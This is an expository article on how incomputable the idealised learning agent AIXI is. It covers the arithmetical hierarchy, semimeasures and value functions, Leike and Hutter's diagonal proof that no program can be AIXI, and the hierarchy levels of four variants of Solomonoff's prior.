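# How incomputable AIXI is: universal agents in the arithmetical hierarchy

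## What does it mean to ask how incomputable AIXI is?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it at length in a 2005 book. AIXI is defined for reinforcement learning, in which the agent takes an action at each time step and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. At the start, AIXI assumes only that some program can describe its environment. It gives every candidate program a prior weight, with more weight on shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes's rule as observations come in. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated weights.

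No computer program can carry out that recipe. However, a program that runs forever can converge to some incomputable quantities but not to others. Logicians classify such differences with the arithmetical hierarchy, which Hadzilacos (2025), in *The arithmetic hierarchy*, a course handout from Toronto, describes as a classification by "degree of uncomputability". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out where AIXI falls in the hierarchy, and Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, revised and extended the results. Following their work requires some computability theory and a definition of AIXI precise enough to place it in the hierarchy.

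### Programs that stop and programs that run for ever

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, is a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) notes that Turing machines can compute the same functions as programs in any standard language, such as C or Python, given unlimited time and memory. Programs and their inputs are finite strings, and one can number all finite strings, so any yes-or-no question about programs is a question about whether some natural number belongs to some set.

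Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program p and input x, whether p ever stops on x. Running p will show that it stops if it does, but if p is still running after a billion steps, it might stop later or never. To prove Turing's result, suppose that some program H could answer the question correctly in every case. We could then write a program D that takes a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. D loops for ever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs for ever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H's output is "runs for ever". H is wrong in this case, so no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

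### Counting quantifiers

The halting problem is incomputable, but a "yes" answer can be confirmed by running the program p until it stops. No comparable procedure confirms a "no". The statement "p halts" means that *there exists* a number t such that p stops within t steps. For any given t, a program can check whether p stops within t steps by running it that long. All the difficulty comes from "there exists", which ranges over infinitely many values of t.

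The hierarchy generalises this observation. A set A of natural numbers is Σ⁰ₙ if "k belongs to A" is equivalent to a statement of the form

∃k₁ ∀k₂ ∃k₃ … R(k, k₁, …, kₙ)

with n alternating quantifiers, the first of them "there exists" (∃), in front of a relation R that a program can decide. A set is Π⁰ₙ if its complement is Σ⁰ₙ, which comes to a definition of the same shape that begins with "for all" (∀). A set with definitions of both kinds is Δ⁰ₙ. So the halting problem is Σ⁰₁. The question whether p halts on *every* input is Π⁰₂: for every input x there exists a t such that p stops on x within t steps.

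| Level | Form of definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ | both ∃ and ∀ | p halts within a thousand steps |
| Σ⁰₁ | ∃ | p halts |
| Π⁰₁ | ∀ | p never halts |
| Δ⁰₂ | both ∃∀ and ∀∃ | p halts and q does not |
| Σ⁰₂ | ∃∀ | p halts on only finitely many inputs |
| Π⁰₂ | ∀∃ | p halts on every input |

The lowest level of the hierarchy, Δ⁰₁, consists of the decidable sets. If every "yes" and every "no" answer has a finite confirmation, a program can search for both kinds in parallel, and one search must succeed.

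Only alternations between the two kinds of quantifier count towards a formula's level. Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, because a single number can encode a pair, as the LessWrong reference article *arithmetical hierarchy* explains. A quantifier over a fixed finite range doesn't raise the level either, because a program can check every case. Each level contains everything below it, because one can always add a quantifier that doesn't change the formula's meaning.

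A definition with few quantifiers gives an upper bound on a set's difficulty, and hardness gives a lower bound. A set A is hard for a level if, for every set B at that level, some program translates each number k into a number f(k) such that k belongs to B exactly when f(k) belongs to A. Halting is hard for Σ⁰₁. To prove this, let B be any Σ⁰₁ set, so that k belongs to B exactly when some t satisfies R(k, t). We translate k into a program that tries t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when it finds one that satisfies R(k, t). This program halts exactly when k is in B. Similarly, "p halts on every input" is hard for Π⁰₂, because we can translate k into the program that, on input x, searches for a t with R(k, x, t). A set that belongs to a level and is also hard for it is called complete for that level, and its upper and lower bounds match.

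Emil Post characterized the same levels in a different way, using oracles. A halting oracle is a device that correctly answers any question of the form "does p halt on x?". By Post's theorem, a set is Σ⁰₂ exactly when a program with access to a halting oracle can list its members, so a set is Δ⁰₂ exactly when such a program can decide membership. In general, the Σ⁰ₙ sets are those that a program can list using an oracle for a complete problem one level down. For example, a program with a halting oracle can test whether p halts on every input by checking the inputs in order. If p fails to halt on some input, the program will eventually find it, so it can confirm every "no", but confirming a "yes" this way would take infinitely many checks.

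Turing's argument about D applies unchanged to programs that use an oracle, so no such program can decide which programs with the same oracle halt. There are therefore infinitely many levels.

### Guesses that settle without notice

Halting oracles do not exist, but Δ⁰₂ questions are special because an ordinary machine can still make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Consider "p halts and q does not". A program can run p and q in parallel, starting with the guess "no". If p stops while q is still running, the guess changes to "yes". If q stops later, the guess returns to "no" and stays there. The guess changes at most twice and ends up right, but nobody can tell whether a "yes" is final, because q may still stop.

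The number of changes need not have a fixed bound. For example, we can approximate the length of the shortest program that prints a given text by starting with the length of a program that simply contains the text, then lowering the guess whenever a shorter program turns out to print it. The guess can drop only finitely often, so it eventually reaches the true length, but we cannot tell when it has.

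Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied procedures of this kind in separate 1965 papers, Putnam under the name of trial and error. Joseph Shoenfield had already proved that the sets a program can decide by eventually correct guesses are exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets, a result now called the limit lemma. One direction has a short proof. If the program's guesses about whether k belongs to a set A settle on the correct answer for every k, then k belongs to A exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a definition of the form ∃∀. Equally, k belongs to A exactly when every stage is followed by another "yes", which has the form ∀∃. So A is Δ⁰₂.

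For the other direction, suppose A is Δ⁰₂. Then the statements "k is in A" and "k is not in A" can each be written in the form "there exists an a such that for all b …". At stage s, a program tries a = 0, 1, 2 and so on, testing each a in both statements for every b up to s, and guesses whichever statement first has an a that passes. Only the true statement has an a that passes for every b. Every false candidate tried before that a eventually fails, and after the last one fails, the guess never changes.

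This is why Δ⁰₂ is the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach. The obvious procedure for guessing whether p halts on every input fails. It displays "no" while it waits for p to halt on the next input, and briefly switches to "yes" each time p does. If p halts on every input, the display alternates forever. By the limit lemma, no other procedure converges to the right answer for every p, because the problem is Π⁰₂-complete and therefore not Δ⁰₂.

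Leike and Hutter compare a limit computable function to an anytime algorithm. One can stop the program at any moment and get a preliminary answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent.

### From sets to functions with real values

AIXI's definition uses probabilities and expected rewards, which are real numbers. Leike and Hutter assign levels to real-valued functions by turning each function into a set. For a function f from strings to real numbers, the set contains all pairs (x, q), where x is a string and q is a rational number, such that f(x) > q. The function is Σ⁰ₙ-computable if this set is Σ⁰ₙ, and likewise for Π⁰ₙ and Δ⁰ₙ.

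At Σ⁰₁, the definition picks out the functions that a program can approximate from below, which are called lower semicomputable. If a program can list the pairs (x, q), the largest q it has listed so far for a given x is a guess that never falls and converges to f(x). Conversely, given guesses that rise towards f(x), a program can list (x, q) as soon as a guess exceeds q. *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) gives a standard example of such a number, the sum of 2⁻ᵉ over every e for which the e-th program halts. Running all programs in parallel and adding each term when its program halts gives totals that rise towards the sum. No program can compute the sum to arbitrary precision, because its binary digits show, in order, whether each program halts.

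A function is upper semicomputable if a program can produce guesses that fall towards its value. When a function can be approximated from both below and above, its value lies between the two guesses, and the gap between them bounds the error at every step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call these functions "estimable" in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Most writers call them computable, as does *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025).

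The definition by pairs causes a problem when f(x) equals q exactly. Let f(p) be 2⁻ᵗ if program p halts after exactly t steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running p for k steps gives f(p) to within 2⁻ᵏ, so f can be computed to any desired precision. But f(p) > 0 exactly when p halts, so the set of pairs is undecidable and f is not Δ⁰₁ under this definition.

The same mismatch occurs one level up. Let g(p) be 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the first input on which p fails to halt, and 0 if p halts on every input. At stage s, a program can guess that n is the first input on which p has not halted within s steps. The resulting values of 2⁻ⁿ converge to g(p) for every p. But g(p) > 0 exactly when p fails to halt on some input, which is a Σ⁰₂-complete question, so the set of pairs is not Δ⁰₂.

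Leike and Hutter treat "the set of pairs is Δ⁰₂" and "some program's guesses converge to f(x)" as the same condition. The first implies the second, but the function g shows that the converse is false. Under the definition by pairs, the Δ⁰₁ functions are also not closed under subtraction. The function f + √2 passes the Δ⁰₁ test because its values are never fractions, and the constant √2 passes too, but their difference is f, which fails.

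None of this is a serious problem. Under the definition by converging guesses, sums, differences, products and quotients of limit computable values are also limit computable, provided the divisor isn't zero. Leike and Hutter's own proof for division uses converging guesses. They say in a footnote that their results also hold under a slightly different definition, for which they cite Valenti (2016). "Limit computable" is best taken to mean that the guesses converge. One limit computable value then exceeds another exactly when there is some positive gap and some stage after which the guesses for the first stay ahead by at least that gap, so whether it does is a Σ⁰₂ question. Whether two such values are equal is a Π⁰₂ question, and in general no program can settle it even in the limit.

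For a single real number r, the mismatch disappears. The fractions below r and the fractions up to and including r differ by at most one fraction, which a program can store in its text. *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) describes Zheng and Weihrauch's hierarchy for single numbers, which replaces ∃ and ∀ with alternating suprema and infima of a computable array of fractions. The computable numbers are at Δ₁, and the numbers that a program can approximate in the limit are at Δ₂. Counting alternating limits gives the same levels, according to *Computability of extender sets in multidimensional subshifts* (2024).

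Functions whose *inputs* are real numbers raise a further difficulty, because a program can read only better and better approximations to such an input. Every computable function of a real number is therefore continuous, which Ziegler cites in *Revising Type-2 Computation and Degrees of Discontinuity* as the main theorem of recursive analysis. Even the function that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others is not computable, because it jumps at 0. In a June post, *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, Wyeth (2026) announced an introduction to this area, written with Hutter and aimed at the theory behind AIXI. For real inputs, Wyeth had to assume extensionality (roughly, that the output depends on the number and not on which sequence of approximations represents it) and was still unsure whether the assumption is necessary.

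AIXI's level probably does not depend on the answer. According to the discussion under the post, Solomonoff induction, the prediction method Hutter built AIXI on, takes discrete inputs and returns real outputs. Real inputs arise only when one adds and multiplies those outputs to compute a value, and these operations are usually lower in the hierarchy than the predictions.

### Environments that may stop

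For AIXI, an environment is a rule that produces percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. The notation ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) denotes the probability that environment ν produces percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes actions a₁ to aₜ. Percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones. Leike and Hutter assume that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

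With ordinary probabilities, the chances of all the possible next percepts add up to the chance of having got this far. A program that generates percepts, however, may stop producing output halfway. Then some probability goes missing, and ν is only a semimeasure:

ν(history so far) ≥ sum of ν(history so far, then e) over all percepts e

The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the empty string has probability 1 and every longer string of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. The strings "0" and "1" each get probability 1/4, so half of the probability is lost at the first bit. This corresponds to a source that prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever. If no probability is lost at any string, ν is a measure.

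Hutter could not simply exclude the leaky environments. AIXI's hypotheses have to form a list that a program can work through. The lower semicomputable semimeasures form such a list, since each corresponds to a probabilistic program, but no algorithm can pick out the programs that never lose probability. Doing so is similar to deciding whether a program halts on every input, and about as hard.

The meaning of the lost probability is less clear. One can read it as the chance that the agent dies, or as the failure of a hypothesis to make any further prediction. Wyeth and Hutter develop both readings and know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death.

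AIXI's beliefs are a weighted sum of all the environments on the list, the universal mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The weight w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on a fixed reference computer, called the universal machine. Changing the universal machine changes the weights and hence AIXI. Some theorems about AIXI's level hold for every universal machine, while others hold only for a machine constructed for the proof.

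The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, because a program can work on all the environments in parallel and keep raising its lower bound on the total. So ξ is one of the environments in the list it mixes over. It also loses probability, since some of its components do. Because ξ is at least w(ν) · ν for every listed environment ν, it gives positive probability to anything that has positive probability in a listed environment.

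### Value and the three agents

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every history. Comparing policies requires a number for how well each will do, and this number could be infinite if the future is unlimited. A discount function γ prevents this by giving each step t a nonnegative weight γ(t), where the weights have a finite sum. Leike and Hutter also require γ to be lower semicomputable. For an agent with a finite lifetime, γ is zero after its last step. Let Γₜ be the total weight of step t and all later steps.

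The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is the expected sum of discounted future rewards, divided by Γₜ to keep it between 0 and 1 (if Γₜ is zero, so is the value). It satisfies the equation

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [γ(t) · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(π, ν, hae)]

where a is the action π takes after h, the sum runs over the possible next percepts e, and r is the reward contained in e. Because V appears on both sides, Leike and Hutter call it the recursive value. Missing probability contributes nothing to the sum. An environment that stops is thus worth exactly as much as one that goes on for ever with reward 0, and any reward the agent received before the stop still counts.

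Wyeth and Hutter give an example that one can check by hand. An environment offers two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it the environment ends with probability one half before paying. Let γ(t) be 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. For a policy that always chooses action 2, the payment at step t arrives with probability 2⁻ᵗ and carries weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the value is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3. The recursion gives the same figure. If the value is v at the start, it is v again after every step the environment survives, so v = ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · v), and v = 2/3. The cautious policy wins. (Rewards of 1 and 2 break the rule that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but halving both leaves the comparison as it is.)

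Hutter's 2005 book used another formula, the iterative value W, which counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Leike calls this formula "incorrect and inconvenient" in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

The optimal value V∗(ν, h) is the highest value any policy can achieve from h onwards. Its calculation can be pictured as a tree search to depth m, which takes the maximum over actions at each of the agent's moves and the average over percepts at each of the environment's moves, with m then growing without limit. A policy is optimal for ν if it attains V∗(ν, h) after *every* history h, including those it would never bring about. Under the assumptions above, an optimal policy always exists. After each history h, it takes an action a that maximizes V∗(ν, ha), where ha is h followed by a. If two actions share the highest value, which is called an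 argmax tie, the policy can take either.

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of V∗(ν, h) after every history h, for some fixed positive ε such as 0.001. This is a weaker condition than optimality, and it never requires distinguishing two actions of exactly equal value from two whose values differ very slightly.

The three agents differ only in their environment. AINU is an optimal policy for any given lower semicomputable environment ν, which may stop. AIMU is an optimal policy for a lower semicomputable environment μ that is a measure. Such an environment is computable because the probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length add up to 1, so subtracting the rising lower bounds on all the others from 1 gives a falling upper bound on each. AIXI is an optimal policy for the mixture ξ. Because ξ is itself a lower semicomputable environment, AIXI is a special case of AINU,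 and every upper bound on AINU's level also applies to AIXI. Results about AIMU do not carry over to AIXI, because ξ loses probability and is therefore not a measure.

### A policy as a set of numbers

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks sets of natural numbers, but a policy is a function from histories to actions. Leike and Hutter therefore represent a policy π as the set of all pairs (h, a) such that π takes action a after history h. A history is a finite string over a finite alphabet, so each pair can be coded as a natural number, and the policy becomes a set of these numbers. Deciding this set amounts to computing the policy, because a program can find the action for h by testing the pairs (h, a) one action at a time until it reaches one in the set.

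If a policy's set is Σ⁰ₙ, it is also Δ⁰ₙ, unlike the halting problem, which is Σ⁰₁ but not Δ⁰₁. The policy avoids action a after h exactly when it takes one of the other actions, and there are only finitely many of those. The statement that it takes one of them is a finite disjunction of Σ⁰ₙ statements, so it is also Σ⁰ₙ. The set and its complement are therefore both Σ⁰ₙ, which makes the set Δ⁰ₙ. The same argument works for Π⁰ₙ. This is why upper bounds for policies are always Δ levels, while those for functions such as ξ can be Σ or Π levels.

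Because of ties, "AIXI" can refer to many policies even once the universal machine is fixed. The claim that AIXI lies at or below some level means that at least one optimal policy does, while the claim that AIXI is not computable means that no optimal policy is computable. Without this convention the question would have no sensible answer, because if ties occur after infinitely many histories, a policy could break them according to the answers to an arbitrarily hard problem and still be optimal. ε-optimal policies allow even more freedom, since they can also choose among actions of nearly equal value, and an upper bound again concerns the easiest policy that qualifies.

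## Why can no computer program be AIXI?

If a program chose AIXI's actions, an environment could run the same program and reward the agent for taking any other action. AIXI's beliefs include every computable environment, including this one, so an optimal agent would eventually act differently from the program. The same argument is simpler for prediction, where the learner only watches a sequence.

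### A sequence built against its predictor

The counterpart of ξ for prediction is the universal prior M, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output begins with the string x when its input is a stream of coin flips. Like ξ, M is equivalent to a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so M(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x) for every μ in the sum. The probability that bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x).

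Suppose a program could compute M. We could then write a second program that prints a sequence z₁z₂z₃… one bit at a time. Before each step it works out how likely M makes a 0 and a 1, given the bits so far, and it prints the less likely one. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so each printed bit has probability at most 1/2. Multiplying over the first t bits gives

M(z₁…zₜ) ≤ 2⁻ᵗ

But z is now a computable sequence. The sum that defines M therefore includes a measure μ that gives probability 1 to every initial segment of z, and

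M(z₁…zₜ) ≥ w(μ) > 0

for every t. The weight w(μ) stays fixed while 2⁻ᵗ shrinks. If w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the two inequalities contradict each other at the 1001st bit. So M is not computable, and since Leike and Hutter use nothing about the universal machine except that it gives μ some positive weight, the proof works for every machine.

A program that computes M to any desired precision still can't always tell which of two nearly equal probabilities is smaller. But it can estimate each to within 0.1 and print the bit with the lower estimate. That bit has probability at most 0.6, and 0.6ᵗ also eventually falls below w(μ). Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, deals with randomised predictors in much the same way. Legg also points out that the program for z is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor's own program, because it adds only the instruction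 to do the opposite. A simple predictor therefore fails on a simple sequence, to which M gives a correspondingly large weight.

The sequence z also exists for the real M, but no program prints it. The sum therefore has no term for z, and the second inequality no longer follows.

### Putnam and the universal learning machine

Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper. The target was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the two conditions that Putnam showed to be incompatible:

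- If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability of the next item in the pattern must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there.
- At any point, a program must be able to work out a number of further confirming items that would bring the probability above 1/2.

We can break any method that is supposed to meet both by printing 0s until the method's probability of another 0 passes 1/2, then printing a 1, and repeating this forever. Each wait must end, because "only 0s from here on" is a computable pattern. The whole sequence is also computable, yet the method gives each of its infinitely many 1s a probability below 1/2. This construction requires less of the method than the first one, because it only has to detect that one probability has passed 1/2, not compare two.

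Putnam concluded that a "cleverest possible" learning machine could not exist, but thought that scientists had a better method than Carnap's. Of the hypotheses proposed so far, they can accept the first that fits all the data. This method will settle on any true computable hypothesis, provided someone proposes it. Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, finds the comparison unfair. No program can list all and only the computable hypotheses, so Putnam's scientists need an incomputable source of ideas. A Bayesian learner with access to the same source would do just as well. The diagonal argument therefore applies to every method of prediction, not just Carnap's.

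M satisfies the first condition but not the second. Sterkenburg explains why it satisfies the first by comparing probability measures with ordinary functions. No program can list exactly the programs f₁, f₂, f₃, … that halt on every input, because g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would then also halt on every input but differ from every function on the list. A program can list *all* programs without this contradiction, because fₙ(n) may never produce a value, which leaves g(n) undefined. Similarly, a weighted sum of all the computable measures is not computable, while M, like ξ, belongs to the class it sums over.

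Sterkenburg (2026) concludes in *Solomonoff Induction* that this escape ultimately fails. Prediction needs the ratios M(xb)/M(x), which are harder to approximate than M itself. These ratios are limit computable, but if we therefore accept all limit computable predictors as legitimate, M has to compete with a larger class. The first construction, run with a halting oracle, then produces a limit computable sequence on which M fails. The same problem arises at every higher level of the hierarchy.

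### An environment built against its agent

The incomputability of M does not by itself prove that AIXI is incomputable. A policy outputs only actions, and the best action can be obvious even when the probabilities behind it are incomputable. If one button gave more reward than the other in every possible environment, always pressing that button would be an optimal policy that is trivial to program.

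By Theorem 23 of Leike and Hutter, no computer program can be AIXI. To prove this, suppose that some program computes a policy π that is optimal for ξ. Define an environment μ that always shows the same observation. It gives a reward of 0 as long as all the agent's actions have agreed with π, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. A contradiction follows in seven steps.

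1. The environment μ is computable, because it only has to run π and compare actions. So μ appears in the mixture ξ with some weight w(μ) > 0.
2. Let π act in μ, and let hₜ be the history before step t. The policy π never deviates from itself, so every reward is 0 and V(π, μ, hₜ) = 0 for every t.
3. By on-policy value convergence, V(π, ξ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) tends to 0. Hence V(π, ξ, hₜ) tends to 0.
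4. Since π is optimal for ξ, V∗(ξ, hₜ) = V(π, ξ, hₜ). At some t, therefore, V∗(ξ, hₜ) < w(μ).
5. Let π′ be a policy that deviates from π at that history hₜ. In μ it earns 1 at every later step, so V(π′, μ, hₜ) = 1.
6. The value of π′ in ξ is at least its value in μ times the updated weight of μ, because no other environment can contribute a negative amount. The updated weight is w(μ) · μ(hₜ)/ξ(hₜ). Here μ(hₜ) = 1 and ξ(hₜ) ≤ 1, so V(π′, ξ, hₜ) ≥ w(μ).
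7. Putting these together, w(μ) > V∗(ξ, hₜ) ≥ V(π′, ξ, hₜ) ≥ w(μ), which is impossible.

Step 3 uses on-policy value convergence, a theorem from Hutter's 2005 book. By this theorem, the value ξ assigns to a policy converges with probability 1 to the policy's true value along the history that the policy generates. In this environment, the convergence has a short direct proof. The number ξ(hₜ) never rises as t grows and never falls below w(μ), so it converges to some c > 0. Given hₜ, the probability under ξ that the next k rewards are all 0 is therefore at least c/ξ(hₜ) for every k. This bound tends to 1 as t grows. Rewards are at most 1, so the value of continuing with π is at most 1 − c/ξ(hₜ), which tends to 0.

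The convergence covers only what happens if the agent keeps following π. An environment that always gives reward 0, whatever the agent does, produces the same history as μ while the agent follows π, so that history cannot distinguish the two. The all-zero environment will usually have the larger weight because its program is so short. AIXI may therefore never assign a high probability to deviation being rewarded. It deviates because the value of continuing approaches 0, while the value of deviating never falls below w(μ).

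The proof uses π only along this one history, so it also shows that AIXI's sequence of actions is incomputable even when AIXI sees the same observation and reward 0 at every step.

In more rewarding environments, AIXI's behaviour can be computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights under which AIXI strongly expects that departing from some computable policy will bring reward 0 forever. AIXI then always follows that policy, provided the policy's value in the true environment isn't too small. This is compatible with Theorem 23, because an optimal policy must also specify the right action after every history that never occurs.

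The theorem covers every universal machine and every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. It assumes that some future reward always counts (Γₜ > 0 for all t). For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, only finitely many policies differ within those steps, and a program could store the best one as a table. In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime m as an input and prove that no single program finds the optimal policy for every m. Both versions show only that AIXI is not computable. The stronger lower bounds hold for universal machines designed for the purpose.

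### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Suppose that π is computable but only ε-optimal, for some fixed ε such as 0.001. Most of the proof still holds, but step 4 fails because the optimal value V∗(ξ, hₜ) no longer has to fall to 0 along with the value of π, and may stay almost ε above it. A contradiction then requires the updated weight of μ to exceed ε. The program for μ contains the program for π, so if π's program is 1000 bits long, w(μ) is typically near 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Updating barely raises this weight, because the all-zero environment fits the history equally well.

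A harsher environment doesn't help either. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses one that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from π's and 0 otherwise, so the best possible value is always 1 and the value of π is always 0. This is enough to show that no computable policy comes close to optimal, even on average over time, in every computable environment. But that criterion measures the shortfall in each environment separately, whereas ε-optimality measures it in the mixture ξ, where the environment's tiny weight shrinks it again.

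The argument does work with an environment whose first observations reveal which policy it is built against. Number all programs, and let K(n) be the length of the shortest program that prints n, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−K(n)) then add up to at most 1. Let ν be the environment that picks n with probability 2^(−K(n)), outputs n ones and then a zero, all with reward 0, and from then on behaves like μ with the n-th program in place of π. This ν is lower semicomputable, so it has a positive weight w(ν) in ξ that does not depend on n.

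If the agent's actions during the opening are fixed, the probabilities that ξ gives to the different openings are lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1. By a standard theorem of Leonid Levin's, the probability of the opening for n is then at most C · 2^(−K(n)), where the constant C doesn't depend on n. The updated weight of ν after that opening is therefore at least δ = w(ν)/C for every n.

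Given a computable policy π, we let n be its number and repeat the seven steps from the end of that opening. The value of following π tends to 0 as before, while the value of deviating is always at least δ. So for every universal machine there is some ε > 0 (any ε below δ works) for which no computable policy is ε-optimal.

δ depends on the machine and could be extremely small, so this argument doesn't exclude a universal machine for which some program is 0.001-optimal. The argument also relies on requiring a policy to do well after *every* history, including an opening that π might never reach. If a policy only had to be nearly optimal at the start, the result would fail. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which the policy's value at the start is within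 ε of the best possible.

### Why a faster computer would not help

None of these proofs limits the supposed program's time or memory. Legg explicitly allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data. Limits would change little, because a sequence that defeats a predictor can be generated by running the predictor and flipping each bit it predicts, which takes barely more resources than the predictor itself uses.

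Running a program whose guesses converge to M's predictions and stopping it after a while also doesn't help. As Sterkenburg observes, if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is another computable predictor.

A longer program can learn to predict more sequences. Legg shows that for each n, a predictor of roughly n bits can learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits generates. The predictor stores one number, the count of programs up to that length that keep printing forever. It runs all the short programs in parallel until that many have produced enough output, and then predicts from one that matches the data. No predictor much shorter than n bits can learn all these sequences, so no single program can do so for every n.

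The obstacle is that AIXI's class of environments contains every environment that can run a computable agent. Narrowing the class can remove this obstacle, and Carnap's reply to Putnam did so. Carnap would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it, and thought that no physicist would take seriously a law about prime-numbered positions. A computable method can learn all the patterns of Carnap's type, and the sequence built to defeat that method is not one of them. Computable versions of AIXI also restrict the class, by limiting the length and running time of the programs they consider.

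Giving the agent a halting oracle removes the contradiction only if the environments don't have one. If the environments have one too, an environment can again run the agent's policy and reward any deviation from it. Reflective oracles, which answer some questions at random, allow agents and environments to share an oracle without this contradiction.

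## How incomputable is the prior that AIXI learns with?

The adversarial sequence shows that Solomonoff's prior M is incomputable, but it doesn't show how incomputable. The degree depends on how the prior treats programs that stop printing, and on whether we want the probability of a whole string or of the next bit. Leike and Hutter worked out the levels of four versions of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy. Their theorems are about predicting sequences, but the upper bounds for M also hold for AIXI's mixture ξ, because a program given the actions as input can approximate ξ in the same way.

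### Four ways to treat a program that stops

M(x) is a sum over the programs p for which the universal machine finishes printing x after reading exactly the bits of p. Each program contributes 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the length of p, because that is the chance that coin flips produce p. Some programs stop right after printing x, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x).

Solomonoff's normalisation, Mnorm, shares out the missing probability at every step. It starts from 1 for the empty string and continues with

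Mnorm(x0) = Mnorm(x) · M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

and likewise for x1.

The measure mixture, written M̄, throws the stopping programs out instead:

M̄(x) = limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n

A program that prints ten bits and stops contributes nothing once xy is longer than ten bits. M̄(x) is therefore the probability that the output begins with x and goes on forever. M̄(empty string) is less than 1, but M̄(x) always equals M̄(x0) + M̄(x1), so a single division normalises it, giving M̄norm(x) = M̄(x) / M̄(empty string).

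The four priors differ on a toy machine that has probability 1/2 of printing a single 0 and stopping, 1/4 of printing 000… forever, and 1/4 of printing 111… forever. The probability that the first bit is 0 is 3/4 under M and Mnorm, 1/4 under M̄, and 1/2 under M̄norm. After a first 0, the probability of another 0 is 1/3 under M and 1 under the other three.

The levels are as follows. Δ⁰₃ is the counterpart of limit computability (Δ⁰₂) for programs with a halting oracle.

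| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation, given the string so far |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁, not Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| Mnorm | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| M̄ | Π⁰₂, not Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |
| M̄norm | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |

Leike and Hutter proved the negative entries in the last two rows only for a universal machine that they built for the purpose.

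### Why predicting is harder than the prior itself

To approximate M(x) from below, a program runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) whenever some p completes x. The total only rises. Prediction, however, needs the quotient M(x1)/M(x), and a quotient of two rising numbers can move either way. Suppose the parallel run turns up these four programs, in this order:

| Program found | Bound on M(01) | Bound on M(0) | Estimated chance of 1 after 0 |
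|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits long, prints 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 bits long, prints 00 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 3 bits long, prints 01 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 bits long, prints 00 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

On some inputs the machine runs forever and prints nothing, so M is not a measure, and no program can identify all of these inputs. If M were a measure, lower bounds on it would yield upper bounds, and the estimate's error would be easy to bound.

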